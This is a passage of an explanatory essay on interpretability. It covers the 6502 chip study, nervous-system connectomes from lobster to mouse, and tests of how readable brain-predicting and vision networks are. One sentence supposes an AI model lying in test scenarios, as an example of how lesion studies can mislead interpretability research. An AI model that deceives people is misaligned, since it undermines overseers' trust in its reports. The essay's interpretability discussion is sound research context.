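Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor as a neuron, counting every change from off to on as a "spike". Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its activity varies with some property of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's recent activity against the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the chip's design shows that the five they present have no direct role in setting it. They suspect the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. If a program ran one routine while drawing a dark sky and another while drawing bright ground, every transistor that was busier during the second routine would seem tuned to brightness.

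The researchers also measured how 64 transistors varied together. Almost every pair was nearly uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Brain recordings show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, which neuroscientists often hope will reveal how neurons interact. On the chip, very simple interactions between transistors produced this combination.

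Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors gave signals much like those from an electrode that picks up a whole patch of brain tissue. An fMRI voxel averages activity in a similar way. Different parts of the chip had different rhythms, which were by-products of its calculations. The power of the signal fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some scientists take that pattern as a sign that a brain organises itself close to a tipping point between order and disorder, but this is hard to believe of a processor.

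To find out which regions influence which, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality. The method compares two predictions of the activity Y of one region at time t. The first uses only the region's own past, and the second adds the past activity X of another region:

Y(t) = Σₖ aₖ Y(t−k) + error

Y(t) = Σₖ aₖ Y(t−k) + Σₖ bₖ X(t−k) + error

If the second prediction is clearly better, X is said to Granger-cause Y. Jonas and Kording used the past 20 time steps and accounted for the other recorded regions. The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who did not know the design could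 not have told the correct links from the false ones. A false link can appear, for instance, when an unrecorded signal reaches one region slightly before another.

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording arranged their activity in a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximated it as a product of two much smaller tables:

X ≈ WH

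Table H contains six signals that vary over time, and table W gives the strength of each signal in each transistor. Neither table may contain negative entries. One signal closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the switch between reading from memory and writing to it. The method therefore found real variables, but Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they identified the signals by comparing them with 25 that they already knew. The results show that the processor has a clock and uses memory, but they fall far short of explaining how it adds.

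### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists learn what a part of the brain is for by studying what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the microprocessor by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each of three games still reached its first picture. The change made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the 3,510 transistors tested.) Some of the 186 stopped only Donkey Kong, so by the usual reasoning their function would be to run Donkey Kong.

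For example, suppose the damaged transistor belongs to the AND gate in the table above, and that forcing it on holds the gate's output at 0. The gate is then wrong only in the last row, where the carry should be 1, because the carry in the other rows is 0 anyway. The lowest binary digit of a number is 1 only if the number is odd, so the chip makes mistakes only when it adds two odd numbers. It still gets 4 + 1 right, but it calculates 5 + 1 as 4.

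Suppose also that Donkey Kong has to add two odd numbers before it can draw its first picture, and that the other games don't. The damage then stops only Donkey Kong. But the transistor does the same job in every game, helping to carry a digit. The games differ in which numbers they add before their first picture. If a programmer rewrote Donkey Kong to avoid that addition, the "Donkey Kong transistor" would disappear without any change to the chip. A fourth game might need the transistor too, and Pitfall might crash a second after its first picture, when the test has ended.

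The experiment does show that Donkey Kong fails to start because this transistor is stuck. It doesn't follow that the transistor is for Donkey Kong, and the chip's history rules that out, because the 6502 came out six years before the game.

The other results are just as easy to misread. If damaging a transistor stops every game, the transistor might belong to the clock, the decoder or an adder, and the experiment doesn't show which. If the damage changes nothing, the transistor might still be essential for an instruction that none of the games used before displaying its first picture. Likewise, if deleting a unit from an AI model stops it from lying in three test scenarios, the unit may do something general that those scenarios happened to require.

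### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, in Science News, reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their response to the same situation, have spare circuits that can compensate for damage, and rewire themselves whenever they learn. A chip runs any program on the same hardware, whereas in a brain, Sejnowski said, the software is the hardware. Evolution also specialised the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip. In *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), in The Economist, the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux says the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be, because it calculates in sequence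 and a brain does many calculations at once.

Most of these differences should make the brain harder to analyse. Spare circuits can hide the effect of removing a part, and a system that rewires itself may change between experiments. Jonas and Kording point out that the chip also has far fewer parts than a brain, behaves the same way every time, and contains one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

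Evolution could have produced a brain region specialised for recognising faces, but the processor was designed in 1975, before Donkey Kong existed, so no part of it could have been made for that game. Removing a part or measuring its tuning may therefore reveal more about a brain than about a processor. Jonas and Kording accept that tuning curves are arguably better justified for brains, but note that careful studies have found very varied responses even within one brain area. They advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, and claim only that there is little reason to expect these methods to be more meaningful on a brain. This claim seems fair for most of the methods they tried, but less so for removing parts.

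Zador, who hopes to build AI whose mistakes are familiar to people, largely agreed with them. He told Science News that it is unclear whether current methods would ever reveal how the brain computes. If he is right, engineers who closely copied a brain would at first be copying something nobody understands.

### Better experiments on the same chip

Jonas and Kording admit that three video games are a poor choice of experiment. Each game uses many parts of the chip at once, and they recorded only its first moments. If they had made the processor repeat a single operation, such as an addition, they could have learned much more by removing transistors. They chose not to because neuroscientists can't make a brain do the same. Even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement together. People who study an AI system can choose its inputs freely, but they can't easily find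 an input that makes a large network do only one thing.

Jonas and Kording could also have removed larger parts. Removing the console's separate graphics chip, for example, might roughly separate drawing from calculating. They don't count this as understanding. It would help someone repair the console, and similar knowledge about brains helps surgeons, but it only locates a function and doesn't explain how the part performs it.

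In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes working up from single transistors. An experimenter would apply voltages to one transistor and measure the result, then do the same with a handful of transistors to identify the types of gate, and then with a small circuit such as an adder. The wiring diagram would show how the modules fit together. This could well work on the 6502, because its designers built it from modules with definite inputs and outputs. Benster doubts it would work on the brain, since nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

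The dispute is partly about what counts as success. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* relies on the reader's sense of what an engineer knows. In response to that paper and to Lazebnik, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that the field needs formal definitions and offers one based on interventions.

### Later attempts to recover a chip's design

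Jonas and Kording had suggested using the chip to test new methods. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used it to test whether a neural network could learn to recognise causes from recordings alone. They disturbed every transistor that behaved differently from the rest, at 320 points during a game, and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. Only around 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors in a typical stretch were cause and effect. They trained the network on recordings from half of the chip and the correct answers, then tested it on the other half. On a measure of precision where 1 is perfect, the network scored about 0.48 for Donkey Kong, compared with 0.13 for both correlation and Granger causality, and it did about as well on the two games it had not trained on.

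So better methods exist, but this one needs thousands of known answers from the same kind of system, and it recovers pairs of transistors rather than modules. The effects of the disturbances also depended heavily on timing. One transistor influenced many others at one moment but very few at two earlier ones, which is a further reason to distrust conclusions about what a single part is for.

Engineers have much more success when they start from what they know about chips. Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the analysis to larger designs such as RISC-V, a modern family of processors. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, recovered a readable design for a small RISC-V processor of 1,648 gates. They began with a netlist from which they had removed every name. For each group of related registers, their software collected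 the gates that determine the group's next values, and a language model rewrote those gates as the kind of code engineers use to design chips. A separate program then checked by mathematical proof that the code behaved identically to the gates. A result counted as a success only if it was proven correct and removed more than 60 per cent of the basic logical operations.

The method succeeded at least once in 17 of 21 combinations of model and chip design, while giving the model the whole netlist succeeded in 6. In one of two attempts, an earlier version of the method also recovered a design with 20,794 gates, far more than the 6502 has transistors. The 6502's complexity is therefore unlikely to be why the neuroscience methods failed.

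Efe and colleagues' success depended on how they divided the netlist. When they used general-purpose algorithms that look for densely connected clusters, all 12 attempts produced code that was provably correct but still close to a list of gates. The successful division relies on knowing that a chip stores its state in registers and updates them at each tick of a clock. Jonas and Kording had similarly said of their own failure that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that their study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs.

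Even with such a theory, the work is difficult. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing chip wiring, and could reproduce the key results of only seven with the materials their authors had published.

Testing whether someone has understood a chip is also surprisingly hard. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HWRE-Bench*, point out that a correct netlist predicts exactly what the chip will do at every tick. It would be a perfect model by the standards of a brain score, although it explains nothing. Their benchmark therefore gives no marks for returning the netlist, and asks AI agents to do tasks such as finding planted faults or repairing the design. In one task, 33 per cent of the agent's actions went into analysing the circuit's structure. After Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions, this fell to 2 per cent, and the agent mostly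 built its own model from the chip's specification and compared that model's outputs with the netlist's. It passed 6 of 9 runs before the change and 3 of 5 after. There were few runs, but they show that an agent can find the faults in a circuit while hardly looking at how it works.

The chip experiment shows that complete data and unlimited freedom to intervene are not enough to make a system understandable when the methods include no theory of its parts. Engineers have such a theory for chips because other engineers designed the parts, whereas nobody designs the parts of a trained network. Jonas and Kording noted that complex trained networks remained opaque even though researchers could inspect everything in them, and suggested that the brain may be hard to understand for the same reason if it learns similarly.

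## What complete maps and recordings of nervous systems have explained

Neuroscientists now have almost as much data on a few animals' nervous systems as Jonas and Kording had on their processor, which may be a poor stand-in for a brain. They have mapped every neuron and synapse, the junction where one neuron releases a chemical that excites or inhibits another. In the smallest animals, they can also switch on single neurons and watch the others respond. If resembling a brain were enough to make a system understandable, real nervous systems should be the easiest to understand.

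### A dozen neurons in a lobster

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits, with roughly a dozen neurons, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order about every one and a half seconds. Neuroscientists know which of these neurons connect and can explain the order. The pacemaker neurons burst on their own and inhibit the rest. After each pacemaker burst the others rebound, first a neuron called LP and then the PY neurons, until the next pacemaker burst silences them.

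This is close to the kind of account that Jonas and Kording wanted for the chip, but it leaves open how strong each connection is in a given lobster and how each neuron reacts to its inputs. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precise these settings must be. They simulated a simplified circuit of three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have five or six strengths, from absent to overwhelming, and each neuron came in five or six versions, which made 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 different circuits. About a fifth of them fired in the right order. Of these, 452,516 also fell within the normal range, based on recordings from 99 lobsters, on all 15 measures, such as burst length.

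The successful circuits had little else in common. Every combination of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

When many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, an accurate description of one animal may be wrong for the next, and an average may be wrong for all of them. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two connection strengths is 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1, so both circuits work. A model built from the averages, 2.5 and 2.5, fails because their product is 6.25.

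Real animals do differ in this way. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the settings that matter to the circuit. Crabs with different settings all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, and the differences show only when conditions become so extreme that the rhythm breaks down. Two AI systems that behave alike in every test might also work differently, and fail differently in conditions nobody tested.

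A better wiring diagram, or connectome, would not be enough to explain how a neural circuit works, because it would still omit the neurons' own electrical properties. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms and randomly changed both these properties and the synapses. In all 100, changes to the electrical properties disrupted the rhythm more easily than changes of the same relative size to the synapses.

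### The worm's 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 1986 it became the first animal with a published connectome, after about ten years of work. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes researchers tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. The map has helped explain how particular sensations lead to particular movements, and which neurons take part in crawling forwards and backwards. But forty years later, nobody can predict from the wiring alone how activity will spread through the worm's head.

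In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured directly how signals spread from one neuron to others. They bred worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow more brightly when active. They held 113 worms still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and filmed the others. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

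Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, using the number of synapses to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to determine whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to respond more, but across all pairs the simulation fitted the measurements worse than a model that gives every pair the same average response. They next adjusted the strengths and signs to best fit the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

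Part of the reason is that neurons also signal to cells they don't touch, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak connections, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found another 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some in less than a second.

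The mutants' activity matched the wiring better than ordinary worms' activity did, but the match was still poor, so drifting chemicals cannot be the whole explanation. The simulation may have been based on wrong assumptions about the neurons. The mutants were also not quite normal, since they crawled at no more than a fifth of the usual speed even when free to move. Randi and colleagues point out that drifting chemicals may suit a tiny animal particularly well, and could be slower or weaker in a large brain.

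Chemicals of this kind can also change what a neuron does. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a neuron in the crab's stomach circuits that normally fires only in the pyloric rhythm. When the experimenters added a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule, the neuron also began to take part in a second, slower rhythm. Its wiring did not change, so a connectome could not have shown whether it was taking part in one rhythm or both.

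The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, but each measurement combines every route a signal can take from one neuron to another. To explain how the worm decides to reverse, researchers still have to work out which routes matter.

### Simulating a fly

The adult fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete connectome of its brain. The FlyWire project published it in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the first version by hand took about 33 person-years. Newer maps add the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. One, released in September 2026, covers a male fly with 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

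Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a simulation with very few assumptions. Every neuron has the same electrical properties. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts and changes according to

τ dv/dt = −52 − v + g

where τ is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons, which dies away within a few milliseconds. When v passes −45, the neuron fires. Each neuron downstream of it then receives an addition to its g of

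± n × 0.275

where n is the number of synapses between the two, and the sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses are active at once, or if fewer are active several times in quick succession.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275, choosing it so that activating the simulated fly's sugar sensors would drive the neuron that lifts its mouthparts. Because they fitted the simulation to that response, the independent evidence comes from their test of 106 other types of neuron. The simulation predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly lift its mouthparts, and 10 did when the researchers activated them with light in living flies. Of the 95 types that the simulation predicted would have no effect, only four had one. The simulation also narrowed the model's 127,400 neurons to 47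 that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. It predicted that 14 of these are necessary, which is few enough for a person to study.

The simulation's mistakes are also informative. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its mouthparts, but has no effect in the simulation. Phantom appears to inhibit a second neuron that itself inhibits feeding. In a living brain, that second neuron is probably active most of the time, so silencing it has an effect. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. The simulation also gets a neuron type called Usnea wrong, seemingly because Usnea depends on neuropeptides, which the simulation leaves out.

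Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended the approach to the nerve cord and kept all of Shiu and colleagues' parameter values. They tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known, using pass criteria they had written down beforehand. Seven passed outright. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of the synapses onto its target. The escape pathway failed at its last step because the neuron that triggers take-off drives the muscles partly through a direct electrical link, which the map does not include. It worked once the researchers added such a link by hand.

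The researchers also put the network in a simulated body and had it look for the source of a smell. It reached 95 per cent of the sources, while a version in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had its partners shuffled reached 18 per cent. So the particular wiring matters. But this doesn't show that the wiring contains the whole skill, because the researchers wrote the rule that turns the body towards the side where an attractive smell is stronger. The network only had to supply a number for how attractive the smell was.

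One result shows that a model can behave correctly for the wrong reason. Real flies learn to avoid a smell that comes with punishment. After similar training, none of 20 simulated flies approached the smell, but none of 20 approached it after the punishment signal alone either. In a real fly, a given smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of the neurons that store such memories. In the simulation, about two thirds of them were active with or without the smell, so the punishment affected nearly all of them. When Minnick and colleagues weakened one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, the simulated flies learned to avoid the smell only if it had come with the punishment.

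Training makes this kind of error much harder to notice. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, but they call it "biologically meaningless" because worms have no legs and the trained network could compensate for almost anything. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network with the fly's wiring learned to control a fly's body even without the synapse counts or the signs of the connections. This model may be useful engineering, but it can't show how a fly walks if a worm's wiring would have worked as well.

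### Circuits that researchers can read

Some parts of the fly's brain are about as well understood as the adder in a chip. The clearest example is its compass, a ring of neurons in which a single patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. Neurons in the patch excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest of the ring, which keeps the patch in one piece. When the fly turns, other neurons with slightly offset connections push the patch around the ring by a matching amount. Minnick and colleagues cite a simulation of this circuit that worked over a wide range of settings, so the pattern of connections explains most of the circuit's behaviour.

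Motion detection is another. In the 1950s Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out from the way beetles turn that an eye could detect motion by comparing two neighbouring points, A and B, with a delay d:

R(t) = A(t − d) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − d)

If a spot of light reaches A first and B 20 milliseconds later, and d is also 20 milliseconds, the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so R is +1. If the spot moves the other way, R is −1. Decades later, researchers who knew from the formula what to look for found neurons in the fly that respond to motion in one direction, and traced the inputs that let those neurons compare neighbouring points. The real circuit is more complicated than the formula.

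In both cases theorists had proposed a mechanism before anyone had a full wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording had no such proposal to test when they analysed the chip as neuroscientists. The circuits are also unusually regular. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, compares the fly's visual system to a convolutional network because the same small circuit repeats across the eye. Kyllmann and Keesey note that this repetition lets researchers sort thousands of visual neurons into a few hundred types and study one example of each. The types are nearly the same in every fly, and for many types geneticists can breed flies in which light activates only those neurons.

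Under these conditions, a map can even lead to an explanation nobody had thought of. Researchers used the connections of a visual neuron type called Dm3 to predict a circuit for detecting shapes, and recordings later confirmed it. Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, found eight neurons that should make the fly's escape neuron easier to trigger. When they activated these eight neurons with light, the escape neuron did become easier to trigger.

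The wiring can also help explain neurons that respond to more than one thing. LT52, a type of visual neuron that researchers first noticed in the connectome, responds weakly to long shapes and more strongly to the fly's own movements. An experimenter who only shows pictures to a motionless fly will conclude that LT52 is a poor detector of long shapes. In the connectome, however, LT52 receives signals from the front legs and from neurons that detect moving objects, and it seems to inhibit the neurons that steer the fly towards such objects. These connections led to the hypothesis, which Kyllmann and Keesey report, that LT52 stops the fly from chasing its own leg while it grooms. No one has yet tested this directly by switching LT52 on and off.

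We can understand what LT52 does because a single task connects the two things it responds to, and because its inputs are only a few synapses from the legs and eyes. Many neurons in the mammalian cortex are many synapses from any sense organ and combine several variables, such as what an animal sees, remembers and is about to do. There may be no short phrase that describes what such a neuron is for.

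### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse has roughly 700 times as many neurons as a fly, and nobody has mapped its whole brain at the level of synapses. The largest attempt so far is MICrONS, which published its main results in 2025. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into thin slices, imaged them, and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. They therefore know both what many of the neurons respond to and which others they connect to, a combination the fly maps lack. They also used the recordings to train models that predict how the neurons respond to new videos.

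The main finding about wiring is that neurons that respond to similar features of the videos tend to connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict, even when they lie in different visual areas. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain how the tissue recognises an object. Many of the connections run outside the cubic millimetre, and at publication people had checked the full length of only a small fraction of the nerve fibres.

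The mammalian cortex may also be harder to understand because learning has a much larger role in it than in the fly's brain, and more data won't change that. Mineault argues that evolution has fixed most of the fly's wiring, and that the wiring determines much of what a circuit does. The compass circuit looks the same in every fly because every fly needs the same compass. Two mice learn different things, so the details that matter in the cortex will often differ between them. An AI system that learns most of what it knows is more like the cortex than the fly's compass in this respect.

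### Easier access to an artificial network

The worm experiment shows that data are hard to get from even a tiny animal. Each worm lasted at most 40 minutes, which allowed about 80 stimulations, and the same stimulation could give different responses in different worms or at different times. Researchers have to kill an animal to obtain its connectome, so they cannot then test an idea on the brain they mapped. They also have to guess how strong each connection is, because a synapse count gives only a rough idea.

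Someone who studies an artificial network has none of these problems. They can inspect every computation, repeat an experiment as often as they like on identical copies, and restore a unit after deleting it. These large advantages may well make an artificial network easier to understand than a brain of similar complexity.

A brain-like system would have the same advantage, as long as it runs on a computer. With the simulated fly, for example, Minnick and colleagues could remove a whole region, shuffle all the connections, or replay a fly's leg movements with its senses switched off, and then start again with the original network. But this advantage comes from being software, so an ordinary language model has it too.

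Resembling a brain could make an AI system easier to understand if engineers copied what makes the compass readable: repeated circuits, a fixed set of unit types, and neurons laid out to match the variable they represent. Knowledge about a brain region could also carry over to a network built like it. Other brain-like features, such as drifting chemical signals, would add variables to track and make it harder to infer what the network does from its connections, although researchers could at least record the simulated chemicals too.

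A close copy of a whole brain would include all of these features, even if no one knew what they were for. Mineault and colleagues see such copies as one possible route to safe AI, but say that solving everything with detailed physical simulations is probably many years away. They also warn that a copy might behave in unintended ways if it got some physical details wrong. Even if the copy were perfect, its makers would at first understand it only as well as neuroscientists understand the original.

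## Whether people can read the models that predict brain activity

Most brain-like AI systems are artificial networks whose activity predicts recordings from a brain, rather than copies of brains. Researchers have full access to these networks but still have to interpret what they find. Several experiments have measured how well people can do so, and a few have tested whether their success is related to how closely the network resembles a brain.

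### An accurate model of the mouse visual cortex

The MICrONS researchers, who mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, also had a model that predicts how neurons in that cortex respond to new videos. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. To build it, they combined recordings from eight other mice, covering about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of video.

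The model has four modules. One uses eye tracking to calculate how the screen looked from the mouse's position. Another turns the mouse's running speed and pupil size into a signal that represents its state. The core, which contains most of the model's capacity, turns the video into features. The last module predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of those features at one place in the picture, using 512 weights specific to that neuron.

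Wang and colleagues then froze the core and fitted only the other modules to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each mouse, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses passed 0.65, after correction for noise. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to reach that level. The frozen core also worked for kinds of images missing from its training data, such as flashing dots and drifting stripes. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. For the 11 per cent with the strongest preferences, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the real angle.

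The weights also contain information about anatomy. From a neuron's 512 weights, a simple classifier could predict which of four visual areas it came from with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. Wang and colleagues call the weights a "functional barcode". Like a barcode, they help identify a neuron without explaining how it works.

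The paper does not explain what the core's features stand for or how the core computes them. The researchers removed or replaced parts of the model to see how much accuracy it lost. Removing the module for the mouse's viewpoint reduced accuracy by 2.3 per cent, and removing the one for its behavioural state reduced it by 2.8 per cent. The main reason for the model's success was the amount of training data. Like removing transistors from the chip, these tests show which parts matter for a result, but not what calculation they perform. Individual features in the core may not mean anything to a person, since a rotated set of features with suitably adjusted weights would make the same predictions.

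Researchers can still use an opaque model to learn how neurons in a mouse's brain respond to images. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes experiments with a predictive model in which researchers split the area that a neuron responds to into two parts, one where the pattern has to stay fixed and one where it can vary. They filled one part with 10,000 different pieces of natural images in turn, kept the other constant, and looked at how the predicted response changed. That is more images than they could have shown a live mouse for each neuron. The paper also reports checks of such predictions in living animals.

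### Noise that a network classifies as a dog

Two lights can contain different wavelengths but look the same colour because they excite the eye's receptors equally. Scientists call such lights metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for artificial networks. A model metamer is an image or sound that differs from a natural one but produces almost the same activity at a chosen stage of a model.

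Suppose a stage passes on only the sum of two pixels. Images with pixel values 3 and 1 and with pixel values 0 and 4 are then metamers. Every later stage receives 4 in both cases, so the model's output is the same. Real stages pass on thousands of numbers, so Feather and colleagues had to search for metamers. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until the activity it produced at the chosen stage closely matched that produced by, for example, a photograph of a dog. If the network discards only information that people also ignore when they recognise a dog, people should see a dog in the result.

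Participants sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The first five networks included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of brain prediction. People recognised metamers from the early stages, but did worse at each later stage and did little better than guessing at the last ones. Many of the metamers from the last stages looked like noise, yet the networks confidently put them in the same category as the original image. Networks trained without labels or on much larger collections of images gave similar results. So did two speech-recognition networks, for which participants identified a word from a list of 793.

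Feather and colleagues also compared 26 vision models' brain scores with how well people recognised their metamers. Two of the four visual areas showed a modest correlation, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For 17 auditory models, the correlation was −0.06 across the whole auditory cortex and 0.58 in a region for speech, which was also not significant. The samples were small and the vision models' brain scores were all quite similar, so the study may have missed a moderate relationship. But a network can predict the brain well and still discard information that people need for recognition.

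Copying a part of the brain did not reliably help either. One modified version of AlexNet began with a fixed stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. Another blurred its signals before reducing their resolution, a standard signal-processing step that prevents false patterns. The two were equally resistant to images designed to fool them, but people recognised the second network's metamers much more often. Feather and colleagues note that biological systems probably avoid false patterns too, so both changes made the network more brain-like in some respect, and it took an experiment to find out which one made its metamers easier to recognise.

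Other networks also mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. This suggests that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network. People might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can test this by making metamers for an individual human brain.

The test does not measure legibility directly. A device that copied every pixel unchanged would pass perfectly, because a photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself. But the results show a danger in a common way of explaining networks. A researcher who sees a pattern of activity appear for photographs of dogs may label it "dog". If the pattern also appears for noise that nobody would call a dog, the label is incomplete, and looking at more photographs won't reveal this.

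### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested legibility more directly. They showed people nine images that strongly activate one unit of an image classifier and nine that activate it least. Each person then had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more strongly. Someone who realises that the unit responds to striped fur, for example, can answer correctly, while guessing is right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each of the 767 units, which came from nine networks.

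There were good reasons to expect newer networks to be easier to understand. Larger networks have more units, so fewer features need to share a unit. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same features. This second reason is a version of the argument that brain-like networks should be understandable, but it is based on similar behaviour instead of similar brain activity.

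People were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the smallest and one of the oldest, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Zimmermann and colleagues also ranked the networks by how closely their decisions matched human ones, and the more human-like networks were no easier to read. Nine networks are too few to rule out a small effect, but this is one of the few direct tests of whether any kind of brain-likeness makes a network's parts easier to understand.

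Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units. In the standard test, one of the two new images was among those that activated the unit most in the whole data set, and the other was among those that activated it least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme images, and people did much worse, and little better than guessing when the examples were synthetic images instead of photographs. So people could often tell what activates a unit most without knowing how it responds to most images. The test also didn't cover what the network uses the unit for, which an explanation of its mechanism would have to include.

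In a follow-up, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. For each of the two new images, it calculates a number Δ: how much more the image resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

p = σ[α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)]

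Δ₊ is the value for the image that activates the unit more, and Δ₋ is the value for the other image. The function σ converts any number to a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's readability score is the average of p over 20 such tests. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results, about as high as the noise in those results allows. The researchers also used the program to pick untested units with very high or very low scores. A new group of 236 people found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring ones hard, as predicted.

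They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet was the most readable. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to be less readable, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within a single network, readability rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

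### Are models with higher brain scores more readable?

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between these readability scores and brain scores, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) compares 135 networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects. The more accurately the networks classified images, the worse they predicted the neurons. Since more accurate networks are also less readable, readability and brain scores might both fall as accuracy rises.

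They need not. Suppose accuracy had a correlation of −0.5 with both readability and brain scores. The correlation r between readability and brain scores would then have to satisfy

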